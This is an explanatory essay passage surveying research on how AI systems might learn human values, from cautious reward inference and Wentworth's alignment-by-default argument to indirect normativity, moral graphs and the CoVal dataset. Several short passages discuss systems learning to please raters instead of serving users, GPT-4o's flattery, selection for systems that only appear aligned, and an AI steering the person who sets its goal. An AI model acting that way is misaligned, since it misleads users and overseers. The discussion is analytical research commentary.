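The detour reduces the robot's reward by 4 if the strange ground is harmless and by 14 if it is valuable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as well as lava. Most unfamiliar things in a house or a street are probably harmless, so a robot this cautious would often waste time. They suggest that it should ask the engineer about anything it is unsure of. If the robot had time to ask, one question about lava would take less time than repeated detours.

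Planning for the worst case also requires a reference point. The reward functions that the robot considers may agree on which of two routes is better but disagree on how good each one is, so the worst case depends on what counts as zero. Of the several reference points the researchers tried, the robot did best when it compared each plan with its average behaviour in the original place. In effect, this made it fall back on what the engineer had planned for, which worked partly because the new places were so similar to the original, with lava on only about 5% of the ground.

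In simulations, the cautious robot ran into lava less often than the literal one. It also did better when the readings from two sensors, which had always matched, began to differ, because it headed for a target that both sensors detected. The researchers then replaced the robot's lava detector with 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. It still learned to avoid lava, because the readings from lava were unlike any in the original place.

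The task became much harder when software classified each patch as grass, dirt or target before the robot processed it. The software had no category for lava and sometimes labelled it a target, which removed much of the evidence that something was unusual. The robot arms described earlier have a similar problem when a feature is missing from their list.

*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) builds on this method by letting a designer write a separate reward function for each of several environments. The robot treats each one as evidence of what the designer wants and combines them. The designer no longer has to find a single reward function that works in every environment, but still has to think of the environments.

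### Pointing to values inside a model

Text contains much more information about people than rooms or reward functions do. People write about what they want, what they regret and what they think of one another, and language models learn to predict this writing. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, asked in *Alignment By Default* (2020) whether a system trained only to make predictions would also learn human values, and whether engineers could then get it to act on them.

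Wentworth begins with the extreme case of a program that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they did, so their values would have to be in it somewhere. But anyone who wanted to use those values would still have to specify which patterns of molecules amounted to wanting something. Wentworth concludes that the hard part is identifying values in a model, not getting them into it. Christiano's complete table of a person's behaviour has much the same problem.

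Real neural networks can't track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Some develop a neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees, although nobody gave them labelled pictures of trees. Wentworth thinks this happens because "tree" is a natural abstraction, a concept that keeps the information that matters at a distance and discards the rest. For example, the exact position of a cell in a leaf makes no difference to someone across a field. He thinks "human" is a natural abstraction too, and that it includes people's values in roughly the way "tree" includes branching patterns. He gave about a 70% chance that a broad class of predictive systems would represent human values in some simple way.

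Engineers would next train the system on labels, such as people's ratings of its answers. Ratings are only a proxy for human values, but if the system already had a good model of those values, using that model might be the easiest way to predict the ratings. The system would then learn to use its model of human values even though the ratings were imperfect.

### When the labels are too good

The plan fails if the system works out how people produce the labels. Suppose a system has one concept of what is good for users and another of what raters approve of, and the two coincide on about 95% of answers. It starts by favouring the first concept by 1,000 to 1. Raters label answers according to the second, but press the wrong button 10% of the time. Each answer on which the concepts differ then shifts the odds towards raters' approval by a factor of nearly six on average. About four such answers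 are enough to cancel the initial odds, and the system will typically see them in its first 80 ratings.

If raters pressed the wrong button 40% of the time, it would take about 1,700 ratings. Noisy labels therefore give the system more time to settle on the right concept, but they also make that concept slower to find. Wentworth says the labels have to be good enough to indicate human values but too poor to reveal how people produced them, and he concedes that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions.

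He put the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the system represents values simply. Combined with the 70%, that gives about 10% overall, or perhaps half that in the long term, when AI systems will be designing their successors. These are one person's guesses from before ChatGPT existed.

The most damaging objection in the replies is that a system that predicts people well will also have concepts of what various groups *say* about values, and these will fit the labels better if the labels come from what people say. Wentworth agreed, and said this was basically why his estimate was so low. In the example above, the 1,000 to 1 head start would shrink to something closer to even odds, and the first one or two disagreements would then usually be enough to decide between the concepts.

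A later reviewer restated the optimistic part of the argument more modestly. If human values are simpler to describe using concepts a system has already learned through prediction, the system will need fewer labels to learn them. It will still need some labels, along with a model of how those labels relate to values. That model depends on normative assumptions that prediction doesn't replace, and it can still be wrong.

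### How language models think people choose

Another reviewer of Wentworth's essay suggested, not very hopefully, saying "human values" to a model and seeing which neurons activate. Something close to this is now easy, since anyone can ask a chatbot what a person wants or will do. The answers give some idea of the model of humans that language models have learned from text.

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several models predict people's choices in 9,831 pairs of gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step, its predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with a rule that always picks the gamble with the higher average payoff, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48 with that rule. GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.61 with the actual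 choices. When asked about monkeys instead, GPT-4o predicted less rational choices, and these were closer to what people chose than its predictions for people were.

The researchers then tested inference in the other direction, from choices to preferences. If someone takes one sweet when she could have had two others, she probably likes it a lot. Models ranked 47 such choices by how strongly each suggested that the person liked a particular sweet. GPT-4o's ranking had a correlation of 0.97 with people's ranking, and 0.87 when the choices were between electric shocks.

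These results are consistent because people also interpret one another's choices as more rational than they are. GPT-4o seems to have learned more about how people explain behaviour than about how they behave. Liu and colleagues suggest that one cause may be editing, which removes mistakes from books and articles before a model learns from them.

This partly supports Armstrong's hope that machines could adopt the assumptions people use to understand each other. GPT-4o had apparently learned some of them, but it had also learned to treat choices as better evidence of preferences than they are, which leads a learner to conclude that Anna prefers crisps. The danger is probably greatest when people make mistakes that nobody has named. People have written a lot about addiction, so a language model would probably include it among the possible reasons for Ruth's smoking, but they have written much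 less about why someone always buys the same snack on the way home.

In a guessing game, newer models including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash also expected their human opponents to be more sophisticated than people are, according to The Daily Star's *AI overestimates human rationality, study finds* (2025). The winner of the game is whoever guesses closest to a set fraction of the average guess. If the fraction is a half, perfectly rational players who expect the same of each other all choose 0, but real players usually choose higher numbers.

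Models also differ from people in ways other than being too rational. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) compares models with people in experiments on business decisions and finds the models more rational on average. One experiment measured how far forecasters adjust to the latest figure, where 0 means ignoring it and 1 means following it completely.

| Forecaster | When conditions are stable | When conditions are unstable |
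|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 0 | 0.94 |
| People | 0.59 | 0.89 |
| LLaMA-70B | 0.36 | 0.71 |
| Qwen-72B | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| GPT-4 | 0.16 | 0.33 |
| DeepSeek | 0.15 | 0.26 |

The models had the same biases as people but reacted less. When conditions were stable, both overreacted, the models less so. When conditions were unstable, people's reactions were close to ideal, while the models reacted far too little.

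Studies also find that people and models decide differently. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) compares their risky choices and advises caution about using language models in place of human participants, especially for important product decisions. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) notes that models have become better at predicting human behaviour across the social sciences, but finds that they make their own decisions by different mechanisms. For example, people's sensitivity to price is unstable in a way that the models' is not. A model can therefore make the same choices as people for different reasons, and its choices may differ from theirs in untested situations.

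### Similar actions, similar ratings

Wentworth's argument also depends on whether concepts learned from prediction help a system learn values from few labels. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions, such as "Pick up illegal items at the post office."

To score a new action, a learner has to decide which known actions the new one most resembles. As a simplified example, suppose people have scored collecting a parcel at the post office 70 out of 100 for morality and smuggling drugs 5, and the new action is picking up illegal items. A learner that considers this mostly similar to smuggling might weight the two scores 20% and 80% and predict 18. One that goes by shared words might reverse the weights and predict 57, which would make the action seem acceptable.

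Wynn and colleagues had 20 language models judge how similar 50 actions were to one another, then measured how closely each model's judgements matched people's. They gave each set of judgements to a simple learner, which spent 1,000 turns choosing among 25 of the actions and receiving rewards based on people's moral ratings. The learner then chose among the other 25 without feedback. Learners given more human-like similarity judgements chose better actions and fewer immoral ones in both stages.

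Models with human-like similarity judgements may also be better in other ways, which could explain part of this result. But the researchers found the same pattern in over 2,300 simulations that varied only the similarity judgements. When the judgements were bad enough, the learner did worse than one with no information about which actions were similar.

The pattern held for most of the ten qualities the researchers tried, including honesty and fairness. The exception was the difficulty of an action, for which human-like judgements didn't significantly help with new actions. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because difficulty varies so much from person to person. The same may be true of many personal values. The ratings were averages from a small group of English-speaking American internet users, and the learner's only goal was to earn high ratings. The experiment therefore supports the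 claim that good concepts make ratings easier to learn from, but it can't show whether a system would act on what people care about rather than on the ratings.

### Knowing what people want and doing it

Someone can predict a person's wishes without serving them, as a con artist may do with his victim. In April 2025, GPT-4o could probably have explained why it is unkind to encourage a stranger's impulsive decision, but OpenAI had trained it partly on ratings from people who liked encouragement. Better knowledge of values can make such a system worse, because it can use that knowledge to please raters. Wentworth expected something like this to be the main way his plan would fail. If engineers try many training methods and keep the systems that seem to do what people want, they may end up selecting for systems that are good at giving that impression.

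One alternative to using labels is to find the part of the network that represents human values and make the system act on it. Wentworth thought this plausible, but pointed out that researchers don't know what kind of thing they are looking for and might not recognise it. Researchers could also ask a language model what people would want and train another system to satisfy its answers. Those answers would be a proxy, and strong optimisation would exploit any errors in them.

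It also matters which concept of human values the system acts on. The reviewer who suggested saying the words aloud distinguished two. The first is whatever people mean by the phrase. A language model certainly learns this concept, but the reviewer called it a "horrific mess" of contradictions. An AI that pursued "human values" in the average YouTube video's sense of the words would probably produce a lot of public displays of virtue and do little to improve the world. The second is what an ideal philosopher would conclude after very long reflection. The reviewer doubted that this was a natural abstraction, since he wouldn't recognise it even after ten examples.

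Wentworth replied that he was much less confident about values themselves than about the things people value, such as trees, cars and other people. Cultures mostly agree about what a tree is but disagree far more about what matters. A predictive model may therefore provide most of the concepts needed to describe what people care about without showing what they would value if they had time to think.

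## Predicting what people would judge after more thought

A considered judgement is what a person would conclude with more time, information and reflection. Few records contain one, because such judgements take a long time to make. A student can "like" a video lecture after watching 30 seconds of it, but might need five hours of fact-checking to find its mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, tried to address this scarcity by collecting both quick and slow judgements and training software to predict slow judgements it hadn't seen.

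In the time it takes to check one lecture, people could give 600 quick verdicts. What these are worth depends on how well they track the slow ones. Suppose researchers want the average slow judgement of a large group, and have quick judgements from everyone but slow ones from only *n* people. The quick judgements make those *n* slow ones about as informative as

$$\frac{n}{1-\rho^2}$$

slow ones alone, where *ρ* is the correlation between people's quick and slow judgements. If *n* is 100, a correlation of 0.8 makes them worth 278, and a correlation of 0.3 makes them worth only 110.

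### Fifteen seconds or four minutes

In one task, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, for example whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. They couldn't look anything up. They gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had another minute to change it, and then three more minutes. In the other task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true. They could search the web and had up to eight minutes in all. Professional fact-checkers had already ruled on these statements.

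The first task produced 18,577 judgements from 619 people, and the second produced 7,974 from 594. The researchers then tested how well several methods predicted the slow judgements. In one version, they hid 97% of the slow judgements in the training data to imitate a project that could collect very few. The table shows the mean squared error of the predictions, so lower is better.

| Method | Estimation, all slow judgements | Estimation, 3% of them | Politics, all slow judgements | Politics, 3% of them |
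|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Neural network that learns about people and questions | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Regression on everyone's answers to the same question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
| Predict the usual response to a true or false statement, knowing which it is | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

In the first task, the regression lost 40% of its advantage over always predicting 50% when the researchers hid nearly all the slow judgements. In the second, it lost under 30%. This is only partly encouraging, because the regression ignored who was answering and what the question said. It relied on answers to the same question, so it would have been useless for a question nobody had answered. In about four out of five tests, the researchers had also withheld the person's own quick answer, so the results are weak evidence about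 whether a person's first impression predicts their considered view.

Evans and colleagues concluded that their dataset was probably a poor testing ground. People's slow answers differed less from their quick ones than the researchers had hoped. The typical person answered only five questions, so personal differences were hard to tell from noise, and the best two-thirds of participants may all have been equally good. With fewer than 2,500 questions in each task, the software also couldn't learn from the wording which ones people would find hard. A current language model could read the questions and answer many of them itself, but it still couldn't learn stable personal differences from these data.

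Both tasks also have right answers. In the political task, whether a statement was true predicted people's judgements better than the regression did. Nobody has an answer key for questions of value, so success on these tasks might not have carried over to them. The team also tried a matter of opinion, asking researchers how useful machine-learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part.

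### A person with centuries to think

The slowest judgements in that study took eight minutes. Ought, the research organisation that ran the project with Oxford University, describes a plan to go further on its page *Predicting Slow Judgments*. People would make judgements with the help of AI, a fast system would learn to predict those judgements, and the process would repeat with more help each time.

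Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, had already taken the idea to its limit. He proposed giving an AI system whatever goal a person would settle on after an extremely long period of reflection. "Indirect normativity" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for specifying a way to find out what is good instead of saying what is good. The proposal has four main steps:

1. Build a mathematical model of one person's brain, accurate enough to predict what she would think and say.
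2. Describe a simulated environment in which she could reflect for centuries, with a powerful computer to help her.
3. Define the reward function as whatever she would eventually choose there.
4. Have the AI maximise that function.

The AI only has to reason about how the simulation would turn out, not run it. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem*, a blog essay, compares the outcome to the number of primes below 2 to the power of 2¹⁰⁰, which is easy to define but very hard to compute. An AI might be sure that the person wouldn't choose a world without people long before it could work out anything subtler.

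A complete table of someone's behaviour doesn't show which of her actions are mistakes, but it does include what she would say about them after more thought, so she can pick out the mistakes herself. Ruth, for example, might decide after a year without cigarettes that she had never much enjoyed them. The designer still needs the normative assumption that people in good conditions come closer to what they care about, but that is easier to accept than a complete theory of human error.

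Christiano thought the proposal was the first precisely specified goal that wouldn't obviously lead to terrible consequences if a machine pursued it without restrictions, but he didn't think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

### Who reflects, where and for how long

*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that the designer's ethical choices are still hidden in the details of the simulation. Someone has to choose whose brain to model, at what age to start and when to stop. Even whether to simulate hunger is a difficult choice. Hungry people think less clearly and are less generous, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger is like may be part of why people care about others who are hungry.

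These choices matter less if reflection brings people's views closer together. Suppose each year of thought reduces the difference between two people's views by 10%. After 50 years, only about 0.5% of the difference remains, and it hardly matters which person the designer chose. If each year instead increases the difference by 2%, it is over 50 times as large after 200 years. Nobody has watched anyone reflect for that long, so we don't know which case is closer to the truth. According to the essay, the right values might attract nearly everyone in the end, but this isn't certain enough to bet the future on. The essay's preferred approach is to combine many people's reflections, as in Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", although someone would then have to choose how to combine them.

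A model fitted to ordinary behaviour would also have to extrapolate very far, from records of people shopping, working and arguing over a few decades to what they would conclude after thinking for 300 years with a huge computer. If it predicted each thought correctly 99.9% of the time, it would have a 37% chance of getting 1,000 thoughts in a row right, and about a one in 22,000 chance of getting 10,000 right. Many errors would be harmless, since people often get sidetracked and reach the same conclusion anyway. But nobody could check the predicted conclusion against the real person's, and the AI would then optimise for it as hard as it could.

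If the simulated person uses her computer to predict the AI, the AI's behaviour would influence the goal she gives it. The AI could then benefit from behaving in ways that lead her to choose an easy goal. She could avoid this by not modelling the AI at all, but then she would not know how it would interpret her answer.

Later versions are meant to stay closer to ordinary life. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) suggests that a person could judge what happens to her over the next 24 hours and delegate bigger questions to a slightly later version of herself, who would do the same. At each step, she only has to trust someone very like her. The AI still has to predict the judgments of people far along the chain, who may live in a world unfamiliar to it.

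Leake and Persson's *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal* sets out another version in mathematics. Someone receives a file containing a question and later produces a file containing an answer. The AI's goal depends on what the answer would have been if the question had been different. This avoids scanning a brain, but it requires a mathematical way to pick out the two files, and the alternative course of events, from a description of the physical world.

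People could also reflect on actions instead of outcomes. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano defines the value of a world as his own judgement of it after idealised reflection. He also considers having the AI use such judgements of actions, so that the person reflecting could also decide how to act under uncertainty. However, he suspects that a system organised around the value of outcomes might work better.

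### Reflection one step at a time

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object that proposals like these treat people as black boxes. They would rather have people reflect in small steps that others can inspect. Their method produces a moral graph, a network of values with arrows pointing from each value to any that people consider wiser in a particular context.

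They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to when choosing and that matter to that person in themselves. Someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might want it to be open and to suit an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion reflects a value.

Five hundred Americans, representative of the country by age, sex and political affiliation, each chose one of three questions that a chatbot might get. The questions were from a Christian girl considering an abortion, a parent whose ten-year-old wouldn't do his homework, and someone asking what weapons the rioters of 6 January 2021 had used. GPT-4 then interviewed each participant about what the chatbot should consider in its answer.

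Participants often began with a slogan, such as "Abortion is murder". GPT-4 asked what good thing the slogan protected, when they had last acted on it, or what someone they admired would pay attention to. It then wrote a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card for the abortion question was about helping the girl find people with more life experience who could give her perspective. About 97% of participants ended up with a card.

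To find the arrows, GPT-4 wrote stories about people who moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person in each story had become wiser. An arrow went into the graph if most of those asked agreed. The researchers then ranked the values with PageRank, a method devised for ranking web pages, in which each value passes its score along its arrows:

$$r_j = \frac{1-d}{N} + d\sum_{i \to j}\frac{r_i}{k_i}$$

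Here *rⱼ* is the score of value *j*, *N* is the number of values, *kᵢ* is the number of arrows leaving value *i*, and *d* is usually 0.85. A value with no outgoing arrows shares its score equally among all *N* values.

Suppose six out of eight people think helping the girl make her own choice is wiser than giving her a list of facts, and two out of three think helping her choose with someone experienced is wiser still.

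| Value | Votes that it is wiser | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Give her a list of facts | 0 | 0.18 |
| Help her make her own choice | 6 | 0.34 |
| Help her choose with someone experienced | 2 | 0.47 |

The third value wins with one-third of the second value's votes, because it improves on a value that had already improved on another. This lets uncommon insights win, but it also means a few people's votes can decide the result.

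The process took a median of 15 minutes and produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. In a survey afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented. Participants also saw their own value beside one that others considered wiser and one considered less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. For the abortion question, the most common value among people who had had or considered an abortion was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, it rose in the PageRank ranking but fell slightly in a ranking by votes.

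A rating shows which answer someone preferred. The graph adds what she was paying attention to, the situations where that applies, and what she might come to value instead. That possible change in her values is a small, observable part of the reflection that Christiano wanted to simulate.

However, the evidence for the arrows is weak. The researchers designed the stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story might sway people. Showing other participants stories that ran in the opposite direction would have been a useful check. If people approved of those too, the arrows would mostly reflect GPT-4's storytelling.

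It is also unclear how specific the values are. Participants were about as likely to endorse cards written for their own question (38.2%) as cards written for the other two (38.3%). Klingefjord and colleagues take this to suggest that the values generalise, but it could also mean that the cards are too general to give much guidance on any one question. They hadn't yet trained a chatbot on the graph, so the study doesn't show whether people would prefer its advice.

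### Rating the reasons

Raters' written critiques can help train reward models, but each critique comes from one person. In *CoVal*, an OpenAI project, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) collected reasons that other people could also rate. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four chatbot answers to each of up to 20 sensitive requests. They then scored six criteria for a good answer from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this), and could add their own criteria.

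After cleaning, the dataset had 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to cite real trials and another was not to hint that poorer people are lazy. Some criteria conflict. For a question about polygyny in Senegal, one criterion was that the chatbot should give relevant Islamic context and another was that it should not add religious commentary. A shorter version of the dataset keeps up to four popular, compatible criteria for each request.

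To score an answer with the full version, Hitzig and colleagues add up the criteria it meets, each weighted by

$$\text{average rating} \times n^{1/4}$$

where *n* is the number of people who rated it, and then divide by the highest possible total. A criterion that 16 people rated 5 on average has a weight of 10. So does one that its author rated 10 and nobody else saw, which was the case for all the criteria that participants added. The formula therefore gives one enthusiast as much influence as 16 moderately interested people.

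In a second study, 982 people ranked new answers to 140 of the requests. Participants preferred the higher-scoring answer in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, and the scores agreed with the crowd's average ranking on about three-quarters of pairs. The short version did as well as the full one. Results were similar for people who hadn't helped write the criteria, which is good evidence that the criteria capture something people share. The test was rather favourable to the criteria, though, because one of the three answers to each request was a rewrite designed to meet more of them.

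The criteria can show why one answer scored higher than another, which a ranking alone can't. When a parent asked for help talking to a child about the family's beliefs on being gay, one version of GPT-5 scored higher than another because it encouraged the parent to express unconditional love and supplied a short script. Someone who thinks a chatbot shouldn't give that encouragement can remove the criterion that rewards it and see whether the order changes.

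Hitzig and colleagues note that people differ in how well they can say what they want. When cleaning the criteria, they also removed those that were unclear or too subjective to apply. This is sensible for a scoring system, but it may discard values that people hold but struggle to put into words.

### Thick models of value

*Full-Stack Alignment*, a 2025 paper by Joe Edelman, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Ryan Lowe, Oliver Klingefjord and others, argues that records of this kind need more structure because utility functions, lists of preferences and free text are too thin to represent what people value. A utility function gives a craving and a lifelong commitment the same kind of number, and a written principle may be a value, a slogan or a tactic. A "thick" model would distinguish these, represent how people's choices depend on one another, and support reasoning about which values apply in new situations.

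For Ruth, a thick model might record that she cares about being a patient mother and that a cigarette calms her before the children come home. A machine could then look for other ways to give her ten quiet minutes, which neither her purchases nor a rating of cigarettes would suggest. But the model has to treat calm as a means and patience as an end, and people can disagree about this. The rules for what counts as a value are normative assumptions. The paper is mainly a research programme, so we don't yet know whether such models predict people's considered judgements better than simpler ones.

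### Are preferences the wrong thing to measure?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are not basic and that people construct them from their values and reasons, often on the spot. Two people may both prefer a cautious answer about a medicine, one because she values honesty about uncertainty and the other because he dislikes being told what to do. Their preferences will diverge if the cautious answer also includes instructions on what to do. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also deny that a rational person must be able to rank every pair of options. They propose that an AI system follow standards that suit its role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people it affects could agree on.

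Defenders of preferences can reply that the options were just described in too little detail. If the choice is between "cautious and bossy" and "cautious and respectful", the two people's preferences already differ. This works in principle, but researchers need to know which details to include, and they usually find out by asking for reasons. Standards for a role have a similar weakness, since people disagree about what a good assistant would do and someone has to settle the disagreement.

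Another reply is that training requires a score, and even Klingefjord and colleagues want a structure that engineers can turn into something to optimise. They use PageRank scores to rank the values in each context, much as a reward function ranks outcomes, with the advantage that people can see from the graph where the scores came from.

### Options that are on a par

The philosopher Ruth Chang has a more basic objection to scores. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she argues that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She calls such options "on a par".

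Suppose Tom is choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy, and after careful thought finds neither better. If they were exactly equal, a slightly higher salary would make law the better choice. Tom might reasonably say that it doesn't. No single score *v* can represent his view:

$$v(\text{law}) = v(\text{philosophy}) \ \text{ and } \ v(\text{law}^+) > v(\text{law}) \ \Rightarrow\ v(\text{law}^+) > v(\text{philosophy})$$

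where law⁺ is law with the higher salary.

Chang argues that the careers can still be compared, using artists as an analogy. Mozart was clearly more creative than a terrible painter, so musicians and painters are comparable. If the painter then improves a little at a time until he is as good as Michelangelo, it would be odd for one small improvement to make the comparison impossible. Mozart and Michelangelo must therefore be comparable too, even if neither was more creative.

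Critics reply that Tom may not know which career is better, or that "better" is a vague word. Choices alone can't settle this. Suppose people split evenly between law and philosophy, choose law⁺ over law 95% of the time, and still split evenly between law⁺ and philosophy. The Bradley–Terry model can't fit this, because it predicts that law⁺ will beat philosophy 95% of the time too. But Xing's model of attention can, since two versions of the same career are easier to compare than two different ones. Slow judgements would be more informative. If the problem is inattention, people should start to favour one career as they think longer, but if the careers are on a par, people should stay evenly split.

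According to an old argument, anyone with gaps in their ranking is open to exploitation. Tom could swap law⁺ for philosophy, which is no worse, and then philosophy for ordinary law, and end up with less money and nothing in return. He can avoid this by refusing any option worse than one he has already given up. So parity need not make him irrational, although he has to remember his earlier choices.

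Parity matters for chatbots because training can turn a near tie between two options into a strong tendency to recommend one of them. If 55 out of 100 raters happen to prefer advice to study law, the reward model will score that advice 0.2 higher. By the formula that Shapira and colleagues used for flattery, a chatbot that initially recommended each career half the time would recommend law 88% of the time at an optimisation strength of 10. It would steer thousands of people towards law even though neither career is better. Chang thinks people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, and so partly decide who they are. If she is right, a machine should detect these cases and leave the decision to the user. It could do this by using several scores and recommending an option only when all of them favour it.

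### Reasons made up afterwards

Interviews and written criteria help only if people's stated reasons are related to their judgements. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but they explained their choice by the quality of the stockings and never mentioned position.

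People can also defend views they never held. Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) surveyed people on moral questions and secretly reversed some of the statements after they had answered. The researchers then asked them to explain their answers, and 69% accepted at least one reversed statement as their own. Many argued for it. This weakens the most impressive result in the moral graph study. GPT-4 wrote the values cards, so participants may have agreed that a card expressed what they cared about partly because it sounded plausible and was presented as theirs.

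The CoVal results are harder to dismiss, because invented reasons shouldn't predict how strangers will rank new answers. An invented reason can also become a real one if the person starts to live by it. Klingefjord and colleagues try to limit invention by asking about people's past choices, although participants could misremember these too.

Putting a tacit value into words may also damage it. Wilson and Jonathan Schooler (1991) had students taste and rate five strawberry jams. The ratings of students who only tasted the jams correlated with experts' rankings at 0.55 on average, compared with 0.11 for students who first listed their reasons for liking or disliking each jam. The second group had probably concentrated on whatever was easy to describe. In a later experiment, students who analysed their reasons before choosing a poster to take home were less satisfied with it a few weeks later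 than students who had not.

For matters of taste, this is another reason to collect verdicts rather than explanations. For advice about an abortion, the reasons are worth having even if some are invented, because people need to know what they are disagreeing about. The poster study also raises doubt about simulated reflection, because those students had thought harder about their choice and liked it less. Someone who spent centuries analysing her values without living by any of them might make the same mistake.
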